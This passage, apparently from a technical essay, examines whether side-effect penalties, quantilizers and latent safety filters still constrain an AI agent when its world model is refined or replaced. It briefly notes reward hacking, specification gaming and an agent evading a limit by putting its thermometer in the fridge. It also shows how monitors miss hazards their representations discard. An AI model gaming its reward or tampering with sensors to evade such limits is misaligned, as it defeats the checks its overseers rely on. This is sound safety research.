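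The deviation d depends on which states the agent can still reach. Let R(x; y) be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from state x to state y. (Krakovna and colleagues also use a discounted version that penalises delay.) The relative reachability penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all states y. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

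Suppose four states are all reachable from the baseline, and the agent makes one of them unreachable. The penalty is 0.25. Now suppose the agent adopts a finer model in which it can reach every member of any coarse state it could reach before.

| Model | Number of states | States lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coarse states | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Each of the other three split into 33 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
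| The lost state split into 97 | 100 | 97 | 0.97 |
| Every state split into 25 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |

The agent did the same thing in each row. If β is 10 and the harmful action earns 1 more than the harmless one, the agent avoids the harmful action in the first model, where the penalty is 2.5, and takes it in the second, where the penalty is 0.1.

Raising β to 250 would restore the old deterrent in the second model, but no single β can do this for every kind of damage when their penalties change by different factors. If one action destroys a state that the finer model splits into 97, and another destroys a state that it leaves whole, the coarse model penalises the two actions equally, but the finer one penalises the first action 97 times as heavily as the second. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 in each of their small grid environments and chose the one that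 performed best in each. A value chosen this way suits one particular division of the states.

Adding a detail that applies equally to every state does not change the penalty. If a model has one state for an intact vase and one for a broken vase, breaking the vase makes one of the two states unreachable, and the penalty is 0.5. Adding ten temperature bands for the room gives 20 states and the same penalty, provided the agent can reach every band whether or not the vase is intact. But if the finer model records which of nine shelves the intact vase stands on, breaking the vase makes nine of ten states unreachable, and the penalty rises to 0.9. If the model records 99 arrangements of the shards instead, the penalty falls to 0.01, so an agent could become less careful with vases because its model describes shards in more detail.

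A penalty that doesn't average over states can also depend on how finely the states are divided. Krakovna and colleagues compare relative reachability with a simpler measure, 1 − R(s; s′), which is high when the agent can't get back to the baseline state. In one of their environments, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the right or down into a corner from which it can't recover the box. After pushing it to the right, the agent can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box. The exact baseline state is out of reach in both cases, so the penalty is 1 for either push. With this penalty, the agent took the harmful route for every baseline they tried, while relative reachability gave nearly the best possible performance. If the states recorded only the position of the box, the push to the right would be reversible and incur no penalty. If they recorded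 every scuff on the floor, almost any movement would incur the full penalty.

Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, behaves more predictably. Splitting states adds the average uncertainty about which member of a group the agent will be in:

H(fine state) = H(coarse state) + H(fine state, given the coarse state).

The last term is never negative, so refinement can't lower the entropy. If the next state is equally likely to be any of four states, its entropy is 2 bits. If each of the four splits into 25 equally likely members, the entropy rises to 6.6 bits, and a policy that met a cap of 3 bits now breaks it. A policy that met a minimum entropy requirement would still meet it.

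Empowerment, a related measure of an agent's control over its environment, is the highest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state. Splitting states by a distinction that chance alone decides leaves empowerment unchanged, because the agent's actions carry no information about that distinction. Empowerment rises when the agent can choose among the new states. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so going from 4 to 100 reachable states again raises it from 2 bits to 6.6.

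### Where the weights could come from

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in the average and learning the weights from human feedback, because people care more about keeping some states reachable than others. Weights can also protect the penalty against refinement if the weights of the new states in each fibre add up to the weight of the old coarse state. For example, if the lost state had a weight of 0.25 and splits into 97 states, each could have a weight of 0.25/97, and losing them all would still give a penalty of 0.25. Equal weights for all states satisfy this condition only when every fibre splits into the same number of parts.

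The condition fixes the total weight for each fibre but not how to divide it. Suppose the coarse state "vase on the shelf" splits into "original vase" and "identical replacement", and the agent breaks the original and buys the replacement. The coarse model records no loss. In the finer model the penalty can be anything from 0 to 0.25, depending on how much of the old weight goes to the original. The coarse model doesn't determine this split, since it treats the two vases as the same. A designer could set the weights by how often some reference policy visits each state. These weights add up correctly, but they change with the policy, as the mix of sound and sticking valves does in the tank. Asking people again would give weights that reflect what they value, but it would require a new round of questions after each refinement.

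Splitting a state can change the penalty even when the new states' weights add up to the original weight. Suppose the agent can toss a coin once, and the state "tossed", with weight w, is split into "heads" and "tails", each with weight w/2. From the baseline, the agent can reach "tossed" with certainty but each of the new states only with probability ½. If it throws the coin away, it can't reach any of them, so the coarse penalty is w, while the fine penalty is ½ · w/2 + ½ · w/2 = w/2.

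A designer can avoid both difficulties by keeping the old coarse states as the list of what should remain reachable, and using the finer model only to compute the probability of reaching some member of each. This carries the old goals over to the finer model without adding new ones, and under an exact abstraction the penalty is the same as before. However, it never penalises the loss of anything that the coarse model couldn't represent, so replacing the original vase would incur no penalty.

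Attainable utility, which Turner and co-authors proposed in 2019, behaves similarly if the designer fixes the list of auxiliary reward functions in advance. It averages, over that list, the absolute change in how much of each reward the agent could obtain. Each reward defined on the coarse states also defines one on the finer states, and an exact abstraction preserves its optimal values. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that attainable utility generalises their own measure, relative reachability, which is the case with one reward per state. If the designer generates one reward for each state in the current list, the measure again depends on the number of states.

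### Limits that compare several runs

A side-effect penalty compares what the agent did with what would have happened otherwise, so it involves two runs. Many limits in computer security also involve more than one run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by the set of all its possible runs. A rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file" applies to each run separately, and the conservative models above preserve it. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs. One example is a bound on the mean response time over all runs. Another is the requirement that the actions of users with high clearance not affect anything a user with low clearance observes.

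In this field, refining a system usually means removing some of its possible runs, as a programmer does when turning a loose specification into a program. Conservative models fit this definition because every run of the finer model, described in coarse terms, is also a run of the coarse model.

Clarkson and Schneider give a small example of a secure system becoming insecure in this way. A system holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, with no rule about which. Whatever the secret is, the possible outputs are 0 and 1, so an observer learns nothing about it from the set of possible outputs. One permitted refinement always outputs the secret bit. Every run of this refined system was possible in the original, yet anyone who sees the output now learns the secret. This is known as the refinement paradox.

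A hyperproperty survives refinement exactly when it is closed under subsets, meaning that if a set of runs has the property, every subset has it too. The finer model's runs are a subset of the coarse model's, so the finer model keeps any such property. If a property is not closed under subsets, some set of runs has it while a subset lacks it, and refining the set to that subset loses the property.

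Observational determinism is closed under subsets. It requires any two runs that look the same to a low-clearance user at the start to go on looking the same, and removing runs can't create a pair that breaks this. Generalised noninterference isn't. It requires that for any two runs there be a third, with the secret inputs of one and the publicly visible events of the other, and a refinement can remove the third run while keeping the other two. A mean over all runs fails as well. Three runs with response times of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.7 seconds have a mean of 0.9. Without one of the fast runs, the mean is 1.1, which breaks a limit of one second. (The bounds on expected cost in conservative models avoid this because they hold for every way of resolving the open choices, and that stronger requirement is closed under subsets.)

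Whether "differ little from a baseline run" survives refinement depends on how the designer defines it. One version requires every run of the agent to end in a state in which some do-nothing run from the same start could also have ended. Suppose rain sometimes overflows the tank, and the coarse model leaves out the weather. The agent is then allowed to flood the floor, because rain might have flooded it anyway. The finer model has separate starting states for dry and rainy days, and on a dry day no do-nothing run ends with a wet floor, so the same behaviour now breaks the limit.

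A version of the limit that survives refinement would require the water level in the agent's run to stay within five centimetres of the level in every do-nothing run from the same start. But in the coarse model, do-nothing runs on dry and rainy days may differ from each other by more than that, so even an idle agent could break the limit. The designer can check a limit of this form by running two copies of the system side by side and treating each pair of states as one state. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if every violation can be shown with finite pieces of at most k runs, the limit is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system.

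The designer could also cap the distance between the agent's distribution of outcomes and a baseline's. Suppose it rains on 10% of days and, under the baseline, the floor floods on exactly those days. The agent covers the tank when it rains but overflows it on one in nine days without rain, so the floor is still wet on 10% of days. In a model that records only the floor, the two distributions are identical. Once the model also records the weather, the total variation distance between them is 0.2. Merging states can hide differences between distributions but can't create them, so the measured distance from a baseline stays the same or grows as the states get finer. An agent that meets the cap in a coarse model can therefore exceed it in a finer one, even though the cap doesn't depend on counting states.

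### Sampling from a trusted distribution

One limit on distance from a baseline does cover costs that exist only in a finer model. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to an agent that always picks the best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

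Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions above the cut-off have Q(a) = D(a)/q, actions below it have Q(a) = 0, and an action that straddles it receives the remaining probability, which is at most D(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.

Now take any cost c that is never negative, defined on states as fine as we like. Let P(z | a) be the probability that action a leads to the fine outcome z. The expected cost of action a is C(a) = Σ P(z | a) · c(z), which can't be negative either. Then

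expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) · C(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · C(a) = (expected cost of the trusted distribution)/q.

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The proof uses neither the utility function nor the model in which the agent computed it, so the bound covers costs that depend on distinctions the agent's model lacks, including ones nobody has thought of. The proof does assume that P(z | a) is the same whoever chooses a. If the agent observes something before choosing, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q must hold separately for each possible observation.

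Suppose that on 99% of runs the tank's operator cleans the valve and fills only if it is sound, which earns 0.9 and never overflows. On the other 1% the operator skips the cleaning and fills regardless, which earns 2 and overflows with probability 0.2. The operator's overall overflow rate is therefore 0.002. Each plan counts as one action. The careless plan's overflow rate is 0.04 in the coarse model and 0.2 in the finer one, but it has the highest reward in both. A quantilizer with q = 0.04 follows the careless plan on a quarter of runs. Its true overflow probability is 0.05, exactly the bound of 0.002/0.04, and it earns 1.175 on average, compared with 1.25 for the best policy within an overflow limit of 0.05. With q = 0.01 it always follows the careless plan and overflows with probability 0.2, again exactly the bound.

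The bound fails if the hidden cost can be negative. Suppose two plans are equally likely under the trusted distribution and have hidden costs of 100 and −100. The expected hidden cost under that distribution is 0, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may always pick the plan that costs 100. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a weaker guarantee holds when the hidden benefit has an upper limit, and that with no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

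Carey also tested quantilizers on a hill-driving task, a hopping robot and video pinball, using rewards that an optimiser could exploit. The quantilizers did better on the true reward in all three tasks than agents trained to maximise the flawed one. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The bound applied only to video pinball, and even there it wasn't exact because the trained networks only approximated a quantilizer.

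The bound depends on the agent choosing a whole plan at once. If it quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to policies and replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward. With ordinary discounting, the agent can use a policy that depends only on the current state, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time.

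Later methods limit how far the agent's visits to states and actions may drift from those of a base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that in its experiments this consistently did better than comparing action choices alone, and that the χ² divergence, which heavily penalises visits to state-action pairs that the base policy rarely visits, often did better than the more common KL divergence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses χ². Both divergences depend on how the designer divides the states. If the base policy cleans the valve and always fills, and the agent skips the cleaning and always fills, their visits to "half full" are identical and the divergence is 0. If the designer counts sound and sticking valves separately, the χ² divergence is 0.4²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.1 ≈ 1.78.

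A cap on χ² doesn't limit costs to a fixed multiple of the base policy's either. According to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), a policy within a χ² distance ε of the base policy can raise the probability of an action from δ to roughly δ + √(εδ). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, that is about 0.0101, or 101 times δ, and the multiple grows without limit as δ shrinks. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise the same probability to at most 0.001. If all the harm comes from something the base policy almost never does, the quantilizer gives a much stronger guarantee.

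### When the finer model adds actions

The quantilizer's bound doesn't usefully limit the cost of an action that the trusted distribution D never takes. If the finer model includes the bypass pipe, which the operator has never used, D gives it probability 0 and the quantilizer never uses it. The bound still holds, but the agent can't benefit from discovering the bypass. A designer could add the bypass to D, but the operator's overflow record would then be no evidence of the new distribution's cost. Carey proves that if a strategy gives any probability to an action outside the trusted distribution, its hidden cost can be arbitrarily large.

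A finer model may also split an old action into several. Suppose "fill" becomes "fill slowly" and "fill fast". The operator filled fast on 1% of fillings, but nobody recorded the speed, so the designer assigns half the old probability to each. The trusted distribution now makes fast filling 50 times as likely as it was under the operator. If all the harm comes from filling fast, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause up to 500 times the operator's expected harm, instead of up to 10 times. As with the reachability weights, the new probabilities must add up to the old one, and only a record of what the operator did can determine them.

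When actions are continuous, each action has probability 0. Carey points out that any method that chooses its action deterministically then has no guarantee, including methods that maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. A quantilizer keeps its bound because it samples actions at random, with a probability density at most 1/q times the trusted density.

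## Does a learned representation keep the information a limit needs?

The abstractions so far merge known sets of states, but an agent that works from camera images usually learns its abstraction. A neural network, the encoder, turns the images into a list of numbers, the latent, and the agent plans with the latent. Each latent still has a fibre of states, but nobody has a list of them. Any limit that the agent enforces on the latent treats all the states in a fibre alike, so the limit can hold in the world only if the encoder has learned to give different latents to the states that the limit must distinguish.

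### Distractors for the reward

In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) train an encoder whose latent must predict both the reward and the next latent as well as the agent's full history of observations and actions does. To enforce the second requirement, they train another network on the full history and penalise the encoder when that network predicts the next latent better. They prove that the training objective equals a constant minus the shortfall on the two requirements, minus a term for errors in the agent's own models. If the objective can reach that constant and the data cover every history and action, the best encoders group histories by a bisimulation.

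An encoder that kept the whole history would also pass both tests, so the objective alone doesn't make the encoder discard anything. A bottleneck pushes it to discard information by adding a little noise to a latent of fixed size, which limits how much the latent can hold. On a set of control tasks with strong visual distractions, this method achieved the highest mean return among the methods Freed and colleagues compared.

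Their example of a distractor is the leaves on nearby trees, whose positions a self-driving car doesn't need to track. Suppose the car's owner also limits how often branches may scratch the paint, and that scratches affect neither the reward nor the driving. Two moments that differ only in whether a branch hangs into the lane then offer the same rewards and lead to the same future latents. Merging them causes no shortfall on either test, and the bottleneck favours it. The kitchen model lost the silk wallpaper for the same reason, but a designer had chosen its groups and could have spotted the problem.

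A designer can train the encoder to predict the cost as well as the reward, which corresponds to adding the cost condition to bisimulation. This works for limits that people can state before training. If the owner adds the rule about scratches afterwards, the latent is the same with and without a branch, so the agent can't determine from it when the limit applies and needs a new encoder.

### Filtering actions with a learned safety value

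Some limits, such as not spilling the contents of a bag, are easier to recognise than to write down. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) enforce such limits with a latent safety filter, which works like a shield but relies on a learned model of the world.

The filter has two parts. The first is a failure classifier ℓ, which they train on labelled images so that ℓ(z) is positive when the latent z comes from a safe image and negative when it comes from a failure. The second is a safety value V, which satisfies

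V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] },

where z′ is the next latent that the model predicts after action a. If the model's predictions are certain, V(z) is the lowest score the robot would meet from z onwards if it acted as safely as it could. V can therefore be negative before anything has gone wrong. Once a robot arm has yanked an open bag of sweets upwards too fast, the sweets will spill whatever the arm does next. The filter leaves the robot's policy alone while V is positive and otherwise takes the safest available action.

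In experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. But a positive V doesn't mean a failure is unlikely. If an overflow scores −1 and a dry floor scores 1, filling through a sticking valve has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. The filter therefore allows it, although the tank overflows 40% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues mention replacing the expectation with the worst of several sampled outcomes, which would make the filter more cautious.

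They also note that even an exact solution would assure safety only within the robot's own representation of the world. This matters for an agent whose representation grows, because ℓ and V take one particular encoder's latent as input. If the new latent determines the old one, the agent can compute the old latent and apply the old filter to it, as with any pullback. Retraining an encoder doesn't guarantee that the old latent can be recovered, and the same number in the latent may stand for something else afterwards. The designer then has to train ℓ and V again.

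### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested latent safety filters on limits that a camera can't fully check. In the first task, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax must not exceed 72 °C. The robot's default policy leaves the pan where it is, so the filter has to lift it in time. A filter with colour and infrared cameras did so in all 20 trials. A filter with only the colour camera failed to lift the pan in 85% of its trials.

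They call this an estimation gap, because a colour image doesn't reveal whether the wax is too hot. To measure it, they trained a simple classifier to predict the safety label from the encoded image and estimated the mutual information between the two, as a share of the uncertainty in the label. This share was 0.22 for the colour images and 0.80 for the infrared ones. The classifier's accuracy differed much less, at 87% against 97%, because most moments are safe and a classifier can do well by guessing "safe".

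In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice, and it must not spill any rice. The camera shows a spill once it has happened but can't show whether the bottle is full, which Kim and colleagues call a prediction gap. They let the robot tip a full bottle 50 times without a filter and recorded the spill probability each model predicted for the motion that caused the spill. The camera-only model predicted less than 0.2 for more than half of these motions. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper predicted less than 0.2 for only one.

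Their two remedies work differently. For the wax, they trained a model that takes only colour images but must also predict the infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with the infrared camera. The colour images contained no more information about the temperature than before. The extra training seems to have helped the model predict that lifting the pan lowers the risk, without enabling it to tell how hot the wax was.

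The rice experiment kept the same model and changed the filter's threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from recorded failures so that the filter accepts only a chosen share of future failures, provided they come from the same distribution. With a target of 12%, the filter blocked motions with a predicted spill probability above 0.02 for the camera-only model and above 0.24 for the model with touch. Both filters then let the robot pour from a full bottle in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only filter allowed it in 18% of trials and the filter with touch in 60%.

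Each threshold is valid only for the model it came from. If the camera-only filter used 0.24, it would let through more than half of the motions that spill rice. If an agent gained a touch sensor and kept its old threshold of 0.02, it would keep refusing many harmless pours. Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each set of sensors, so their experiments don't show what happens to a limit as one agent's representation improves.

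### Two margins between the latent and the world

A filter can also fail when its model predicts the latent perfectly. To certify the real system, a designer needs one margin for errors in the latent model and another for differences between states that share a latent.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derive the first margin. Let φ be the encoder, f(x) the true next state when the controller acts on the latent φ(x), and g_z(z) the next latent that the model predicts. The latent error e_z is the largest distance, over all the states considered, between the true next latent φ(f(x)) and the prediction g_z(φ(x)). A barrier function b gives each latent a number, and the controller must ensure in the latent model that

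b(g_z(z)) ≥ (1 − α) · b(z), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

Starting from a positive value, b can then shrink towards zero but never cross it. In the real system, the next latent may be up to e_z away from the prediction. If b changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

b(φ(f(x))) ≥ (1 − α) · b(φ(x)) − L·e_z.

Let the margin be m = L·e_z/α. If b(φ(x)) ≥ −m, the right-hand side is at least −(1 − α)m − αm = −m, so the real system stays at or above −m if it starts there. With L = 1, e_z = 0.01 and α = 0.1, m is 0.1. A smaller α gives a larger margin for the same model error, just as a smaller 1 − γ loosens the error bounds for budgets.

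The real system is safe if every latent with b(z) ≥ −m comes only from safe states. Lutkus and colleagues therefore define a latent as safe only if the encoder maps no unsafe state to it. A conservative model uses the same rule for failure states. If the encoder maps at least one unsafe state to every latent, no latent is safe and the theorem gives no safety guarantee.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, put a number on the differences within a fibre. Let h(x) be the true safety of state x, with h(x) ≥ 0 meaning safe, and pick a reference state x_z in each reachable fibre. The fibre defect is

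D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over the reachable states x in the fibre of z.

It measures how far true safety can fall below the reference while the latent stays the same. Their transfer theorem, which they state for continuous time, has three conditions:

- The controller satisfies the barrier condition in the latent model, b has slope at most L, and the latent error is at most e_z.
- The fibre defect is at most some finite D̄ on every reachable fibre.
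- The barrier doesn't overstate safety at the reference states, so b(z) ≤ h(x_z).

If the system starts with b at or above −L·e_z/α, it stays there, and every state x that it reaches satisfies

h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z) ≥ b(z) − D(z) ≥ −(L·e_z/α + D̄).

The first step uses the definition of the defect, and the second uses the third condition. The final figure is negative, so the theorem allows some violation. To guarantee h(x) ≥ 0, the designer must subtract both margins from the barrier and check that the controller can still satisfy the barrier condition with the lowered function, which the theorem doesn't ensure.

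One of the paper's examples shows why the latent error can't replace the defect. The state has a visible part x₁, which the encoder keeps, and a hidden part x₂. The controller does nothing, so x₁ stays at 0.5. The hidden part x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and changes at the rate 0.5 − a·x₂. True safety is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·x₂, the barrier is b = 1 − x₁, and the reference state has x₂ = 0. The latent model is exact, so e_z = 0 in every row.

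| Damping a of the hidden part | Upper limit of x₂ | Fibre defect | Barrier | Lower limit of true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 or negative | None | Infinite | 0.5 | None |

In the last row the hidden part grows without limit, and neither a barrier computed from the latent nor a runtime monitor that uses only latents and actions can certify safety. If a is negative and x₁ stays at 0, a system that starts at x₂ = 0 is safe forever, while one that starts at a slightly higher x₂ becomes arbitrarily unsafe, yet both produce the same latents and actions.

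This happens only when the hidden part is unstable and has no effect on the latent, and safety falls without limit as the hidden part grows. If safety fell only to a floor, a designer could assume the worst case and keep x₁ low enough. If the hidden part decays on its own and the forces driving it are bounded, the defect is finite. For linear systems with bounded visible behaviour, Mootz and colleagues prove under mild conditions that a finite margin exists exactly when safety doesn't depend on any hidden direction that grows.

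They then trained 60 small encoders on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole without leaving its track. Half of the encoders received extra training so that the cart's position could be recovered from the latent. These encoders had a slightly larger average latent error (1.29 against 0.96) but a smaller median estimated defect (0.032 against 0.803). The estimated margins left a usable safe region for 29 of these 30 encoders, and for none of the 29 plain encoders that kept the cart on the track. With the remaining plain encoder, the cart reached the edge while the barrier value was still 0.26.

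The margins are estimates from samples, so even the 29 good encoders have no certificate. The controller can still work without one, since 59 of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track.

Both theorems assume a fixed encoder and a controller whose actions depend only on the encoder's latent. If an agent refines its latent, each new fibre is part of an old one, so true safety can't vary more within the new fibre than within the old one, as long as the reachable states stay the same. The first margin may still grow, because the model has more detail to predict. An agent that acts on the new detail may also reach new states. The defect then has to cover those states too, and the designer has to estimate both margins again.

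### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

Computing the fibre defect requires the true state, which a robot with cameras doesn't have. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) instead uses logged actions that ended safely or unsafely. Two logged images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so the paper divides the latents and actions into cells and counts the safe and unsafe actions in each. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

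For example, suppose the log contains 100 safe actions. Sixty are in a cell with no unsafe actions, 30 share a cell with one unsafe action, and ten share a cell with nine. The overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action in the log must refuse the last two cells, which contain 40 safe actions. It can accept the first cell, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

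They tested three designs on a ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. In each episode a block stands at a random place in the maze, visible in the camera images but absent from the ball's position and speed readings. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. All three designs use the same planner, and the ball brakes when the filter refuses an action.

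In the first design, the filter uses the planner's latent, which is trained to predict the next latent and the action that led from one latent to another. The second also trains this latent to predict the safety label, so that the planner's model and the filter share one latent. The third leaves the planner's model unchanged and trains a separate, much smaller encoder on safety labels only. Mootz and colleagues then trained the same kind of classifier on each latent and calibrated it to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

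| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block only | Scene pairs told apart | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 0% | 39% |
| Trained jointly on safety | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate, safety only | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 72% |

Without a filter the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, those figures fell to 6% and 1%. (For the runs with the planner, that design used the classifier trained together with its encoder.)

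The images showed the block, but the planner's encoder produced almost identical latents for the two scenes in a pair. With the wax, the camera never captured the temperature. A second encoder can recover information that the first one discarded, but not information that the sensors missed. Adding safety labels to the planner's training recovered very little here, so a designer can't assume that an extra training signal is enough.

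All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, as intended, but the one using the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. Most unsafe actions in the data involve walls, and the ball's position is enough to avoid those. The conformal guarantee is an average over all kinds of hazard, so a filter can meet it and still miss many instances of a rare kind.

The overlap also doesn't bound what the deployed filters refuse. Their classifiers can make different decisions within a cell, so a latent with an overlap of 96% could support a filter that refused only 30.2% of safe actions. The overlap depends on cell size too. With 200 latent cells instead of 100, it fell to about 85% for the planner's latent and 37% for the safety latent. If every logged action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder.

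When an agent's representation becomes more detailed, splitting cells can only reduce the overlap measured on the same log, even if the split merely memorises the data, so a fair test would use new actions. The conformal guarantee also requires the encoder and classifier to be fixed before calibration, so each update to either needs new unsafe examples, at least 49 for a level of 2%. The study covers one maze and one world model, and it calibrates on random actions rather than those the planner proposes.

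Keeping the information a limit needs doesn't guarantee a good filter either. When Mootz and colleagues trained the same classifier on the full state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% for the safety latent. The best possible filter on the full state would do at least as well as the best one on the latent, so the difference comes from how well the classifier used its input.

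### Missing information, restricted rules and fitting error

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measure these causes separately in language models. They study a controller that decides whether a model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller receives only the on/off states of a small set of features chosen from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once.

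Every decision has a loss between 0 and 1. Li and Shen compare four averages of this loss, for the best rule with full information about the situation, the best rule using only the features, the best rule of an allowed type using the features, and the rule that training actually produced. Each of these can only be as large as the one before or larger, and the trained rule's total excess splits exactly:

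excess loss = information gap + accessibility gap + fitting gap.

The information gap comes from using the features instead of the full situation, the accessibility gap from restricting the type of rule, and the fitting gap from imperfect training. Better training can reduce only the fitting gap, and a more flexible controller can remove the accessibility gap. No change to the controller can close the information gap, because the controller receives the same input in states it would have to tell apart.

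For each feature pattern, the best rule chooses the decision with the lowest average loss over all situations that produce that pattern. This rule is easy to compute when the set of patterns is finite. In one test on a Qwen model with 16 features, the four losses were 0.338, 0.398, 0.444 and 0.466, so missing information accounted for 0.060 of the 0.128 excess, or slightly less than half.

The main test used SmolLM2, a small language model, with only two features. Two people rated its responses for safety, compliance with the policy, usefulness, accuracy and overall quality, and Li and Shen combined the ratings into a loss. The controller also received the text of the policy that applied to each request. On 96 situations from policy areas not used to choose the features, the information gap was 0.1166 for one autoencoder and 0.1082 for another trained with a different random seed. On an earlier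 set of 80 situations, which included areas used to choose the features, the gaps were 0.0345 and 0.0353.

One pair of requests shows where such a gap comes from. The first is about arranging an accessible meeting, and the second is about fabricating supporting documents. Both fall under the same policy and activate neither feature, so the controller must treat them alike. Helping has a loss of 0 for the first request and 0.8 for the second, while refusing has losses of 0.525 and 0.1. The best single decision is to refuse both, with an average loss of 0.3125, compared with 0.05 for a controller that could tell them apart. Li and Shen chose this pair after looking at the data, so it illustrates the gap but isn't separate evidence for it.

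The loss combines several qualities, so a gap of 0.1166 doesn't mean that 11.66% more responses were unsafe. The result also covers only the two selected features, not everything the model or the autoencoder represents. Two on/off features can distinguish four cases, enough to encode the best of three decisions for every situation, but these two didn't divide the situations that way.

Checking situations in pairs can also miss a conflict. Consider three that give the controller the same input, with these losses:

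| Situation | Ask | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any two situations share a decision with no loss: asking for situations 1 and 2, helping for 1 and 3, and refusing for 2 and 3. But no decision has zero loss in all three. If the controller chooses at random, its expected losses in situations 1, 2 and 3 are its probabilities of refusing, helping and asking, respectively. These add up to 1, so at least one is ⅓ or more.

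When a designer merges states because they share an acceptable action, every pair in a group can share one even if the whole group doesn't. This conflict can't arise with exact bisimulation, where states that each match a third state also match each other. Li and Shen prove that with m possible decisions, every smallest conflicting group has at most m members, so with three decisions it is enough to check pairs and triples. They constructed their example of such a conflict, and the one candidate they found among real model responses didn't hold up when they repeated the test.

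They also tried larger sets of features, each containing the smaller ones. On a fixed table of losses, extra features can't raise the information gap, because a controller can ignore them, and many gaps fell to zero by 64 features. With that many features, though, most situations may have a unique pattern, which would make the best rule a lookup table that might not work for new requests. The language model and its autoencoders also stayed fixed. When further training changes a model, its new features may not include the old ones, so the argument that a controller can ignore the additions no longer applies.

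## Can a limit be carried into a model that lacks the old states?

Further training can replace a model's features, and a new scientific theory can replace the entities of an old one. In either case there may be no merging map g that recovers the old states, and without one a designer can't pull a limit back. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal now refers to something the new model doesn't contain, as would a rule against letting the temperature exceed 22 °C. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, after "ontology", the set of states and entities a model uses to describe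 the world.

A designer could avoid the problem by writing the limit in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the agent's model of physics changes. "The thermometer must never read above 22" means the same before and after. De Blanc rejects this approach for goals because programmers care about changes in the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. The same objection applies to limits, since an agent could obey this one by putting the thermometer in the fridge.

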